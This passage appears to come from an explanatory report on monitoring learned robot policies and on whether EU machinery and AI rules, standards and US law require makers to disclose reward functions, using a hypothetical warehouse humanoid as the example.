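Faults that affect several layers at once are also dangerous. Suppose the policy, the monitor and the filter each miss a hazard 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on one camera, and glare blinds it in 1% of cases, they will all miss the hazard at least ten times as often. A separate distance sensor for the filter would help more than a second monitor that uses the same images. Some sensor faults don't need a learned monitor. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for a frozen camera, for example.

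Rare or gradual damage is also hard to catch. A gripper that squeezes slightly too hard may damage one object in a thousand, or wear out its own joints over months, while every run looks successful. Maintenance records and customer complaints may show this damage before any monitor does.

The most direct way to find unwanted behaviour is for a person to watch a random sample of successful runs with the full instruction at hand. If all 60 runs in a sample are acceptable, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unacceptable runs is about 5%. At one minute per run, the review takes an hour and requires no knowledge of the reward code, but the reviewer has to know how the task should be done.

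## What do machinery and AI rules require of learned robot control?

A company can test, monitor and filter its robots voluntarily, but the law requires some of these measures. It is less clear whether any law also requires the company to disclose or explain the reward function. A hypothetical example is a humanoid robot that carries boxes around a warehouse where people also work. Its maker trained a walking policy in simulation using reward code found by search, then froze the policy's weights before sale. A second frozen policy takes over to restore balance when the robot stumbles, and a camera system slows the robot near people.

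### Duties under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's main rules for such a robot are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, and a 2006 directive remains in force until then. The regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, but exempts those specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories.

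Before selling the humanoid, the maker must assess its risks by defining the robot's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifying hazards, and estimating how likely and how severe an injury would be. The maker must then reduce the risks in a fixed order, first by removing hazards through design, then by adding protective measures, and finally by warning users about any remaining risk. One hazard is a fall onto a worker. The maker could make the robot lighter, keep it away from people, or add a policy that controls the fall. Adding a penalty for falls to the reward code may also make them rarer, but the maker can confirm this only by testing the trained robot.

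This procedure does not mention training objectives. The maker must keep a technical file for at least ten years, and national authorities can request any source code in the file that they need to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as "the currently installed version of the software", written so that humans can understand it. Reward code is not installed on the robot, so it falls outside this definition. The policy's weights are installed, but nobody can read them as a program, so they may fall outside it too. The definition does cover the ordinary code around the policy, such as the program that slows the robot near people. It would clearly also cover a controller that a language model wrote as code, like those of Elmaaroufi and colleagues.

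If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the maker must also describe in the technical file, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the processes used to develop, test and validate it. The maker could describe the reward search here, but it might be enough to say that the policy came from reinforcement learning in simulation. Authorities can also demand any information necessary to demonstrate conformity, so a maker that cites its reward as evidence of gentle movement might have to produce the reward code.

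### Does a frozen policy count as self-evolving?

Under the regulation, an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The notified body may examine a specimen of the design, check each unit or approve the maker's quality system. Makers assess most other machines themselves.

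The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and its recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) support two readings. One recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. This seems to fit the humanoid's policies, which stopped learning before sale. Another recital concerns risks from behaviour that is intended to evolve during a product's lifecycle, and a frozen policy does not evolve. But a third recital justifies outside assessment partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen network shares. Describing a learned network as "programmed", as the exemption requires, is also a stretch.

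The narrow reading, which excludes frozen policies, is more natural because "self-evolving" suggests a system that changes itself, but the text is not conclusive. The narrow reading is harder to apply to a maker that retrains its policy every month on data from its robots and sends them the new version, because each version is frozen but the robots' behaviour keeps changing. On either reading, the maker's risk assessment should address software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale.

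Outside assessment also depends on whether the system ensures a safety function, which is a function that serves a protective measure designed to remove or reduce a risk. The table applies both readings to the humanoid.

| Part of the humanoid | Safety function? | Who assesses it if frozen policies are exempt | Who assesses it if frozen policies count as self-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy | Probably not | The maker | The maker |
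| Balance-recovery policy | Probably | The maker | A notified body |
| Learned person detector, bought as a separate safety component | Yes | Its supplier, if it follows a European standard covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body | A notified body |

The balance-recovery policy is therefore more likely to receive an outside assessment than the walking policy, even though the walking policy may cause the stumble. The distinction is not sharp, since any policy for walking on two legs must also keep the robot from falling. The European Commission could resolve the uncertainty by adding a category of machine to the list of those that require outside assessment. One permitted ground for doing so is uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks, provided that the category also presents a serious potential risk.

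The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects record-keeping. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the agricultural machinery makers' association CEMA, a machine must store data each time its safety software makes a decision. The regulation applies this requirement to control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic, and the data must be kept for one year. Storage need not be expensive, because joint readings take only about a gigabyte a day.

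Where relevant, makers must also design a self-evolving machine to communicate its planned actions to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". A screen showing that the humanoid is going to shelf 12 to fetch a box could meet this requirement. Operators would not learn from it why the policy puts a foot in a particular place, or which reward was used to train the policy.

### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

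The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes the most direct duty to describe a training objective. Its Annex IV requires the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system to include what the system is designed to optimise for. Article 14 covers human oversight of the working system. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

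An AI system in a machine is high-risk if product law requires a third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component of the machine or the machine itself. In July 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them (official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The humanoid's walking policy would probably qualify, because a failure could make the robot fall on someone.

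But the second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation. If frozen policies are not self-evolving, the humanoid probably needs no third-party assessment. Its policies would then not be high-risk under this rule, even if a fall could seriously injure a worker.

The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of product laws under which only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI. The documentation duty and Article 14 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted in the law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements, including those on documentation, human oversight, logs and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

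It is uncertain whether the duty to document what a system optimises for will remain after this transfer. The Commission's new power lets it amend the Machinery Regulation's annex of health and safety requirements, but a separate annex lists the contents of the technical file. The Commission could add a documentation duty to the first annex, or it could decide that the duty is not "relevant". EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French occupational risk organisation, also concludes that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

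The Machinery Regulation may apply for about 18 months before these additions do, and its general safety requirements apply in full during that time. Makers of high-risk systems can also use standards written for the AI Act as evidence of compliance, once the European Union has listed them.

Some robots will fall under the AI Act directly because of how companies use them. The Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and its obligations for them apply from 2 December 2027. If the warehouse used the humanoid's cameras for this purpose, the maker of the evaluation system would have to document what the system optimises for, but would not have to document the walking policy's reward.

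Even if a similar duty applies to the walking policy, its maker could respond with any of three descriptions. The maker could state the designer's intent, such as "stable walking at the commanded speed", provide the fitness function, which shows what the search selected for, or provide the reward code, which shows what the policy learned to collect. An inspector would need all three to see where they differ, because a search can settle on a reward that does not express the goal.

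### Standards and the United States

Standards turn general legal requirements into technical ones. European harmonised standards are voluntary, but a product that complies with one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation. Its requirements cover stopping functions, speed, distance from people and contact forces, among other things. An engineer can test these on the finished robot without knowing the reward function.

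The draft ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that must balance actively and may fall if their power is cut. It is therefore more relevant to the warehouse humanoid than a standard written for robot arms bolted to the floor.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021, addresses explanation more directly by defining levels of transparency for different groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At one level, a user can ask the system to explain its most recent action. A maker could use the standard to decide what to tell each group, but an explanation of an action does not have to include the reward used to train the policy.

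The United States has no general federal law like the Machinery Regulation, which requires a maker to assess an industrial robot before sale. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those for machine guarding, and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Companies often follow the national standard R15.06, which adopts ISO 10218. A warehouse owner may have to show that workers are safe around the humanoid, but these rules do not require anyone to file its reward code.

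### What the humanoid's maker would have to do

The table assumes that the maker sells the humanoid in the European Union in early 2027, before the new AI requirements apply.

| Duty | What it means for the humanoid | Does it reach the reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| File | A risk assessment, design and test records, instructions and a declaration of conformity | Only if the maker uses the reward to show that the robot is safe, or describes it as part of development |
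| Test | Evidence that the robot meets the safety requirements, for example in tests of falls, person detection and stopping | No |
| Log | Versions of safety software installed after sale and related interventions, for five years; safety decisions for one year if the system counts as self-evolving | No |
| Make stoppable | Normal and emergency stops that do not create additional risks, and a remote supervisor's ability to stop the robot or move it to a safe position | No, although a stop may rely on a fallback policy with its own reward |

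The emergency stop rule concerns behaviour, but meeting it can still require knowledge of a learned policy. If the humanoid has to lower itself to the floor in a controlled way when stopped, the maker must show that its fallback policy does this reliably, including while the robot carries a box. The regulation's ergonomic principles also include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A design that depends on a supervisor watching a reliable robot all day to catch its first mistake would fit poorly with this principle.

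Responsibility can shift after the sale. Suppose the warehouse owner trains a faster walking policy on a new reward and installs it, a change the maker had not planned for. If the policy increases the risk of falls so much that the robot needs additional measures to keep it stable, the change is a "substantial modification". The owner then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot and must assess its conformity again. A new reward does not trigger these duties unless it increases risk enough to require additional protection.

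### Behaviour or objectives?

Regulating only behaviour has advantages. Two robots that move identically are equally dangerous, whatever rewards trained them. A rule about movement also covers controllers with no reward function, such as policies that learned from demonstrations. Experienced practitioners misjudge even small rewards, so an inspector who read a page of reward code found by automated search could gain false confidence from it. If makers expected inspectors to read their rewards, they could also search for code with reassuring names and comments. Regulating rewards would also add paperwork for many small businesses, since about 98% of companies in Europe's machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

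But behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers tried, and reading the reward can suggest others. If the humanoid's reward favours speed but ignores clearance, an inspector has a reason to test it in narrow aisles. After an accident, investigators may need the reward to find the cause, and they could not reliably reconstruct it from the robot's behaviour. Storing the code costs almost nothing, and the Machinery Regulation already requires authorities to protect trade secrets.

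The regulation's rule on mechanical plans suggests a possible compromise. Makers must include detailed plans of subassemblies in the technical file only when the plans are essential for assessing conformity. A similar rule could require the maker to keep the final reward, the fitness function, the training settings and sample rollouts for each policy it sells, and to hand them over on a reasoned request. Nobody would have to approve the reward before sale or predict the robot's behaviour from it. The maker would still have to prove the humanoid safe through tests, but investigators would have the training records if it later fell on someone.
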